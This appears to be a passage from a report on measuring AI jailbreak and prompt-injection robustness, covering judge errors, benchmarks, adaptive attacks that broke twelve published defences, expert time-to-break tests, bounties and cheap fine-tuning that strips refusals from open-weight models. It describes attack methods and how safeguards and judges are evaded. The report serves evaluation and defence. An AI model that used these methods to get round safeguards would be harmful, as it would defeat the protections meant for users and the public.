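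A judge may also be easy to fool. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 answers labelled by people. Adding harmless framing to harmful answers reversed 57% to 100% of each chat-model judge's verdicts. It reversed at most 6.7% of the verdicts of a classifier trained for the job, although attackers with access to the classifier's weights fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. A model that habitually adds caveats to harmful answers could therefore look safer than it is, even if nobody designed it to deceive the judge.

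*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that the reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, though its experiments used only small models. It proposes replacing the judge's single verdict with a series of simpler tasks. This is meant to avoid counting false successes, but it misses some real ones.

### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

Three benchmarks from 2024 tried to standardize this measurement. *HarmBench* (2024) aimed to cover a broad range of harms with comparable tests and a robust metric, and its first release ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes how it sorts requests by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by form, such as whether the request comes with background context. HarmBench also supplies a trained judge, which agreed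 with people about as well as GPT-4 did. It fixed the output length for all models because success rates had fallen when models produced longer outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused this drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless.

JailbreakBench standardised experiments with a fixed set of requests, defined threat models and a common evaluation set-up. It also requires researchers to publish their attack prompts so that others can rerun them. Many tests had counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, including vague or useless ones, so StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

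Shared tests removed many accidental differences between studies, but a judge can still be more accurate on some models than on others, so two laboratories that follow the same procedure can reproduce the same distorted ranking. Publishing the tests also lets developers train a model on the requests or tune it to the judge, which can raise its score without making it any more robust, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

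### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that maintains AI benchmarks, includes a jailbreak test in AILuminate. The test sends every request twice, once plainly and once rewritten as an attack, and MLCommons keeps the attacks secret. The resilience gap is the difference between the rate of safe responses to the plain requests and the rate under attack. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covered 39 unnamed systems in 2025. Under attack, 35 received a lower grade than on plain requests, and none did better than "Good". MLCommons warned that the error rates of the judge that rated the responses were "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

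Version 1.0, which named the models, followed in October 2026. It covers eight models with downloadable weights, 24 requests in each of 11 categories of harm, and single-message attacks by someone without access to the model's internals. Its judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for giving practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

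| Category | Plain requests, unsafe | Under attack, unsafe | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Models almost always refuse plain requests about violent crime, but this protection weakens the most under attack. The sample is small, as eight models each received 24 requests, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers out of 192. The requests also aren't typical, because the developers kept only those that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models in a trial, then favoured the ones that most models handled safely.

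The overall figure of 18.65% is an average over 11 attacks of varying strength. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small alterations to the text. An attacker who could try all 11 on one request and keep the best result would succeed more often than the average suggests.

Individual models differ even more. The three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five large ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have misread some answers. The data don't show which explanation is right.

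The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. On 859 answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe, yet the benchmark reports only 18.65% as unsafe under attack. The judge must therefore flag a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than it did in the labelled set, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. One possible reason is that the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The labels also have limits, since nine people labelled the first 40 answers but only one person labelled each of the rest.

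Maple and colleagues accept that their percentages aren't precise, but they consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. Each grade compares a system's unsafe rate with that of a reference model, and anything between half and one and a half times the reference rate is "Good". On the version 0.5 scale, a system could give unsafe answers 23% of the time and still earn that grade. As the formula shows, using a shared reference cancels judge error only if the judge errs in the same way on all systems, and Maple and colleagues don't assume that it does. They chose not to publish each model's results by category because they couldn't give proper margins of error.

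### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index on 1 December, therefore scores models on both harmful and harmless requests on similar subjects. Safeguards can become closer to blanket refusal unintentionally. A filter that blocks every message about toxic chemicals will stop some weapons requests, but it will also stop questions from a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. Maple and colleagues raise a subtler case, in which developers train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. This may do little harm, as few people phrase innocent questions that way, but the model would score better under attack than on plain requests.

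The second rate can also show that a model didn't earn a high safety score by refusing harmless requests. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark for six models. On HarmBench's requests, where 1 is the best score, GPT-5 got 0.98 and Grok-4 got 0.40. On XSTest, a test for needless refusals, both got 0.97. GPT-5's advantage evidently didn't come from refusing more harmless requests, at least not ones like XSTest's. All six models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest, so it may be too easy to reveal smaller differences.

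Artificial Analysis combines its two rates in an average that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. Readers need to see both rates as well, because an average can hide very different behavior. If it counted harmful requests twice as heavily as harmless ones, a model that refused everything would score 67%, the same as a model that responded correctly to 67% of each kind. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs downloadable models without safety filters, because a determined attacker would run them that way. Differences between the two groups may therefore reflect the filters as much as the models.

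### What a usable report contains

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, which makes it impossible to tell whether two rates are comparable. Besides the threat model and the exact system and settings, which every test has to specify, a report that lets someone else use its rate would contain at least the following:

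1. The goals, how the testers chose them, and the written rule that a compliant answer would break. Testers can keep the exact requests and attacks private, as MLCommons does, provided that independent auditors can inspect them.

2. The number of attempts per goal and the rule for combining them, with the single-attempt rate alongside any best-of-K rate. If the testers also keep every response and verdict, others can recalculate the rate for a different K.

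3. The rate for the plain request, repeated as many times as the attack and at the same settings.

4. The success criterion, including how it treats partial answers, and the judge's true and false positive rates on answers labelled by people. These have to be separate for each system and type of attack.

5. A margin of error. If 20 of 100 goals succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%, and that covers only the luck of which goals the testers happened to draw. Uncertainty about the judge widens it.

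6. The share of harmless requests that the same system refused at the same settings, using requests close enough in subject to the harmful ones that a crude filter would block both.

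## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is adapted to the defence, as the attack on MeanSparse was. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead used adaptive attacks to retest 12 published defences for language models. Against most of them, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero. Carlini had also helped break the image-classifier defences of 2018. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

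### The defences and the attackers

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds an instruction that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filter programs that screen text for signs of an attack. The last two depend on a secret. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text distracts a model from a hidden test task. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute request, and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of injected instructions. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten are meant to stop prompt injections.

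The researchers used four kinds of attack, all of which repeatedly propose an input, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. Gradient attacks work well on images but are still unreliable on text, and the team used one only against RPO. The reinforcement learning attack trains a model to write better attacks by rewarding it for inputs that score well. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. For the fourth kind, human attack, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and checked the successes by hand.

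### What the attacks achieved

Seven of the defences can be added to any model, so the team could compare them on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an AI agent carries out simulated office and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Every column except the last shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
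|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case the team tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel had previously missed almost no attacks, but it failed to stop the attacker from redirecting the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

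The "above 90%" success rate depends on the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack's success rate never exceeded 81%, though Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise it. The fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time on that model, both against all seven defences and with no defence at all, so a static test there would give a perfect score even to a defence that did nothing.

Fixed lists contain attacks that somebody has already found, so developers can train a model or a filter to recognise them. A filter may then learn the wording of the listed attacks without learning what makes an instruction malicious. Such a filter will score very well on the list but fail when an attacker words the instruction differently.

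### People against programs

The competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios. Participants collectively beat all of them, whereas the search beat 69%. That comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. In 2025 the best of them still had a small advantage over the search, beating 75% of the scenarios, but the search outperformed the other two.

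In the same competition, no more than 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any model. Many entrants were inexperienced, and nobody told them whether a defence was running. The 100% figure is the share of scenarios that at least one entrant beat, while the 2.4% is a share of individual submissions, so a company and a critic could each quote a correct figure and give very different impressions of the results.

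### One round or fifteen

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains by continuing after a failure. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, in which an attacking model tries to make a defending model break a specific rule. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and receives every earlier response, while the defender starts each round with no record of the previous ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

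| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have called all three models nearly unbreakable. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues submitted to the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives slightly higher 15-round figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, which they have since revised.)

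An attacker with 15 tries would succeed more often than one with a single try even without learning anything, so the researchers ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their previous attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 tries but no history won none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Learning from failed attempts mattered more than having extra tries, and testing with a fixed list of attacks leaves out that learning.

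In another control, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender had a memory of earlier rounds. The benchmark's figures therefore apply to an attacker who can keep opening new sessions, and might overstate the risk for a product that tracks its users. They also come from simplified tasks in which the models had no working tools.

No standard multiplier converts a single-message score into a score for longer conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed commercial models for Cisco and found that the models ranked differently under single-message attacks than in longer conversations. Single-message attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded relatively often, but attacks in conversations succeeded about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco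 finds*.

Attempts aren't independent either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites adaptive tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%.

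### Weak defences or weak tests?

Some of the 12 defences were nearly useless in the retest. For example, adding Spotlighting to Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks only from 100% to 99% and raised the median number of queries from 13 to 14.

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, so an attacker who copies an attack from the internet would probably fail. It also cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to 71% and more than tripled the number of queries a successful attack typically needed, to 46. But most attackers can easily make that many queries, and the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The static score gives a buyer some evidence of protection against those attackers, provided that nobody presents it as a measure of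 robustness.

The 12 also leave out an important group of defences, systems such as CaMeL in which the agent settles its plan before reading untrusted material. The researchers skipped these because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit a limited range of tasks. A related defence, Progent, checks every action against written rules, regardless of what an attacker has persuaded the model to do. Narisetty and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack they wrote specifically to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one attack template, on a small model. However, Progent also held up in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), where an automated attacker made progress against the other four defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attack on GPT-4o Mini. Two modest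 tests can't establish that Progent is secure, but they make it unsafe to generalise from the 12 failures to every kind of defence.

Combining filters protects less against adaptive attackers than simple arithmetic suggests. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but adaptive attackers look for inputs that both filters miss. Nasr and colleagues report beating combinations of filters as well. Supporters of layered protection argue that no single barrier has to be perfect, and developers can also limit the damage when an attack succeeds, as Meta does with a rule that restricts which powers an agent may combine. Layers may also make an attack slower and more expensive. The study by Nasr and colleagues wasn't designed to measure this, since it assumed an attacker with ample computing power and tested only whether each defence would break.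 A regulator deciding how much protection is enough also needs to know how much effort an attack takes, which the UK AI Security Institute's time-to-break tests try to measure.

Layers also make a defence harder to test. In *Position*, which shares two researchers with the retest, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that outsiders have more trouble examining systems that are complicated or whose workings are kept secret. If an attack on such a system fails, the system may be secure, or the tester may not have seen enough of it to attack it properly.

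### The tester's skill

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defence. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%, against the same defenders in the same scenarios. A laboratory that used GPT-5.4 as its attacker would have reported an attack success rate about a third of that found with Opus. Small changes to an attack can matter as much. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler had already broken Circuit Breakers completely by making three changes to the attack used in its original evaluation.

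Published figures for the same defence differ widely. Attackers beat PIGuard 28% of the time in AutoDojo's test on GPT-4o Mini, and between 49% and 71% of the time in the 2025 retest, depending on the model. The tests used different models and gave attackers different feedback. AutoDojo's attacker learned only whether an attempt had worked, whereas the retest's search also received the filter's confidence score.

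Ma and colleagues object that attacks which rely on people are "neither reproducible nor scalable". That is true of the competition, which nobody could rerun with the same entrants, but less true of the automated search. Their own benchmark, AutoDojo, generates new attacks against each defence on a small budget, which they hope will make adaptive testing routine. Language models still lack an accepted minimum attack like AutoAttack for image classifiers. AutoDojo could become one, but developers would then start tuning their defences to it, so it could not replace skilled attackers.

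Even an attack repeated exactly may give a different result. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs three times against each of three models. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 12% on the other two. The low rate on other models is another reason to distrust fixed lists of attacks, since an attack collected from one model is a poor test of another. Unannounced updates to commercial models, which Rando and colleagues also mention, make exact repeats harder.

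The cost of adaptive attacks limits who can check a defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ran its adaptive attacks on only 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable, as running them on every case was too expensive. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that outside researchers broke more than 50 earlier machine-learning defences, and predicts that the expense will prevent a repeat with language models. That prediction was too pessimistic, as the retest of the 12 defences appeared eight months later. But the retest took people from three of the richest AI companies, so a regulator can't assume that volunteers will do the same for every product.

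### What a protocol would have to state

The protocol must first specify what the attacker knows about both the model and the defence. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with the full description. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. The protocol must also specify what feedback the attacker receives after each attempt.

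A query limit means little unless evaluators define what counts toward it. Fifteen rounds in one benchmark, 800 queries in another, and several hundred people trying the same scenario are all different budgets. The limit would have to cover the attacker's practice attempts, restarts after failed runs, and the number of people or programs working in parallel. Reporting attack success at several points within the limit, as in the table of rounds above, would let readers compare tests with different limits.

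Testers also have to decide when to stop. Jain and colleagues stopped after 15 rounds to save computing. Success was still rising at that point, with 23 of the 108 wins coming in the last five rounds. The search by Nasr and colleagues mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. A protocol could require testers to continue until a stated number of further queries produces no new success. If the money runs out first, they should report the result as, for example, "unbroken after 300 queries", not "secure".

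Finally, the protocol should require comparing results with and without the safeguard, as CSET suggests. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time with no defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting, a reduction of 28 points. A reader who saw only the 47% might credit Spotlighting with resistance that the model already had.

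## The UK AI Security Institute: hours of expert effort to break a safeguard

An effort-based metric measures how many hours, queries or how much money an attacker needs to reach a fixed goal, whereas an attack success rate measures the share of goals achieved within a fixed budget. Effort-based metrics suit systems that a determined attacker will always break eventually, because two such systems would both show a 100% success rate under a large enough budget, even though one may take far more effort to break.

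The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests to the same model. Davies, who leads its red team, distinguishes this from getting a model to make one toxic remark. Someone trying to build a weapon needs accurate answers to a long series of questions, and a universal jailbreak gets the model to provide them consistently.

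### Five steps for judging a safeguard

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) gives developers a procedure for deciding whether their safeguards are good enough. Three months later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to an imaginary company whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting, with evidence for each claim.

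1. State the requirement. A company whose policy forbids malicious cyberattacks would require its safeguards to prevent users from carrying them out with the model, and would name the attackers it has in mind. The imaginary company requires the expected harm from its model to stay below a threshold T. Its attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

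2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers from getting access at all, and others keep the first two kinds working over time. The imaginary company trains its model to refuse, filters inputs and outputs, checks identities and bans suspicious accounts. It retrains the model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

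3. Gather evidence. This can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of attacks or automated attacks. UK AISI recommends that outsiders either collect some of it or check what the developer has collected.

4. Plan reassessment. New jailbreaks spread after release, so a good result at launch can go out of date. The imaginary company keeps its red team at work for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

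5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer writes down why, shows the argument to outside reviewers and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

Most of the practical detail concerns the red team, because a lazy or unskilled one would make any safeguard look strong. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors who have evaded safeguards before and paying them a wage plus a bonus for success. The contractors may not own shares in the company, since they would then profit from a favourable result, and the company drops any who do much worse than the rest. Contractors get at least the information and resources a novice would have. They may also start with whichever requests look easiest, which a real attacker with a specific project to complete couldn't do.

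### From hours to risk

The red team's work produces a curve for each tester, showing how many harmful requests the tester got answered after a given time spent evading safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. When the company would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their total instead, because a real ban would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks to measure how much time to add.

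Clymer and colleagues then estimate how much the extra time reduces harm. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after working for time t with an unguarded model. The novice makes Q requests per day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes time E(r). With safeguards, the novice makes the same progress but later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The expected harm per year is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

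where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep working. Subtracting the harm expected if the company released no model at all gives the harm that the model adds.

Suppose 20 novices make an attempt each year. Each needs 60 answers, gets three a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 20 days, and if half of the novices persist that long, one attempt a year succeeds on average. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days and only 5% of novices would persist for 60 days, the average falls to one success every ten years.

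By the same arithmetic, a large number of expert hours may be less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If the search takes seven hours, it adds about a day to the 20-day project and hardly changes the risk. The safeguard is worth much more if a novice would need far longer than an expert, or if bans and daily retraining force the attacker to keep finding new jailbreaks.

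Clymer and colleagues support the example's one-month deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months later because novices need weeks or months to use what they learn, which leaves time to react. A month would be much too long for a harm that takes a few days to carry out, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

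They describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and most of the claims in the safety case rest on expert judgement. Some of its assumptions are false, though a company can choose assumptions that overstate the risk. Overstating it too much would mean restricting harmless products. Even so, a developer who fills in these numbers has to explain why a given number of hours would deter anyone, and a report of the hours alone omits that explanation.

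### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The institute measures how long its testers take to find a jailbreak that extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. This standard excludes vague or garbled answers, which the chatbot tests described earlier often counted as breaks.

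The institute doesn't name the systems. The best-known comparison involves two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests related to biological weapons. Breaking the first system's safeguards took an expert 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Davies gives two more comparisons, and the table shows all three.

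| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, by type of request | about 10 minutes for other harmful requests | about 5 hours for biological misuse |

The last row shows why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while users post shocking answers from its new model. Companies have put extra filters around a narrow set of biological requests, and those filters don't cover other requests. Coverage can be uneven even within one subject, and UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A figure for "hours to break" a model therefore means little without the type of request.

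UK AISI also looked at whether more capable models are harder to break. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition on AI agents succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This is a weak correlation of roughly 0.31, and Davies describes a slight upward trend. Because the comparison used attack success rates, it doesn't directly show whether more capable models take more hours to break. UK AISI attributes the large improvements to the money and effort that companies spend on defences. Greater capability can help an attacker, for example if the model can decode text that a weaker monitoring program can't.

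### The 2026 tests

OpenAI's report on the safety testing of GPT-5.5, from April 2026, contains the clearest later figure. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reported the following month that the break took about six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times after the test, but it had set up the version it gave UK AISI incorrectly, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak confirmed in other outside testers' campaigns, but it doesn't say how long a new break would take.

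In the summer of 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, finding jailbreaks for OpenAI to fix. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round reported at launch, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block the ones it knew about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The hours needed in each round would be more informative than a single timing, because they would rise if each fix made the next jailbreak much harder to find, but OpenAI doesn't report them.

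GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the same family, did well in another test that July. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This is compatible with UK AISI's result, because the institute's testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring program, the exact wording of its rules and its verdict on each message, none of which an ordinary attacker gets. OpenAI had also patched the jailbreaks they reported. Still, a buyer who saw only one of the two results would judge the product line very differently from a buyer who saw only the other.

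The most recent of these reports, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), describes a model that OpenAI considers much harder to jailbreak. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour without badly damaging the model's abilities. The card doesn't give the number of hours they spent, and its section on jailbreak testing lists no round by UK AISI. One part of OpenAI's automated attacks used about 200,000 hours of computing time on a high-end graphics processor, counting only the model under attack. Those attacks had access to the model's private reasoning and found new jailbreaks, for which OpenAI then added protections. Astra may well be more robust than GPT-5.6, but the published figures don't allow a comparison in expert hours.

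### Bounty programmes

A company can also measure effort by offering a reward for jailbreaks and estimating how long people spend trying to earn it. Anthropic has done this several times for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples written to follow a list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on an early version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and 183 people took part over two months. Nobody found one jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, but this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

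Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The new filters raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The tests used different questions and participants as well as different filters, so the extra breaks can't be attributed to the filters alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness in it and no universal jailbreak.

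Bounties attract a wider range of attackers than one institute can employ, and the payment gives them a clear reason to try hard. A company can also keep a bounty open after release, which Clymer and colleagues recommend as a form of continuous testing. The count of hours is much less reliable than the count of breaks, because organisers have to estimate the hours, and time spent out of idle curiosity counts the same as skilled work. Anthropic paid $55,000 for the breaks in the public test, about $15 per hour spent. A professional who expected to earn so little would probably stay away, and a criminal who found a jailbreak might prefer not to report it.

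The rules for submitting answers also affect how hard the test is for the safeguard. According to Clymer and colleagues, a recent Anthropic bounty let people submit an answer as often as every five minutes, with no penalty for wrong ones. Real attackers get no such feedback, and acting on a wrong answer could set them back by weeks, so the test is harder for the safeguard than real use would be. A stricter version would penalise wrong submissions, but it works only if testers don't already know the right answers, and many would after a few rounds.

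### What 300 hours without a break can show

Suppose that testers spend 300 hours attacking a system and nobody breaks it. If breaks occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 300 hours is

e^(−300λ)

The 95% upper bound is the break rate λ at which the chance of seeing no breaks in 300 hours falls to 5%. Solving e^(−300λ) = 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/300, or about one break per 100 hours. The same calculation for Anthropic's first 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak gives an upper bound of one per 1,000 hours.

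This calculation treats all hours as interchangeable, but testers spend their first hours learning how the safeguards react. If every expert needs at least seven hours to break a system, 300 people working for an hour each will never do it. The formula would still give a bound of one break per 100 hours, yet one of those experts could break the system in a working day. Thirty people working ten hours each would be a far better test, although the total is the same.

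It also assumes that the testers are equally skilled. Suppose one tester in 20 can break the system, once every ten hours on average, and the others never will. If 30 people drawn at random from this group work ten hours each, the chance that none of them succeeds is (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−1))^30, or about 38%. The calculated limit would then be one break per 100 hours, which is correct for the group as a whole, whose average is one per 200 hours. But the capable attackers, who matter most, would break the system at ten times the limit. This may partly explain why bounty participants needed thousands of hours per universal jailbreak while UK AISI's experts needed hours, although the systems weren't the same.

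A single successful break doesn't give a precise estimate either. If one expert takes seven hours and the rate is constant, the 95% interval for the average time runs from about two hours to more than 270. The published times of 10 minutes and seven hours differ by a factor of about 42. If each is a single timing of this kind, the interval for that ratio runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. The second system was almost certainly harder to break, because the first fell to a public attack, which is independent evidence that it was weak. But another team could get a very different ratio from the published "40 times".

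Testers can make their results more useful, without running more attacks, by reporting each person's hours and experience separately, including for those who failed to break the safeguard. A statistician can then estimate the chance that one person will break it within 10, 20 or 40 hours, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know than an average rate across everyone.

### Models that anyone can download

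The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are a poor measure of safeguards on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because an attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. UK AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, that the attacker can switch off any separate filters, and that the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

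The relevant quantity is the effort needed to remove the safeguards, usually by training the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this to several of Meta's models for less than $200 each, using one graphics processor. A full measurement would report the number of training examples and steps, the computing cost and the skill involved. It would also check how useful the altered model remains, because an attacker seeking help with chemistry gains nothing from removing refusals if the training also ruins the model's knowledge of chemistry.

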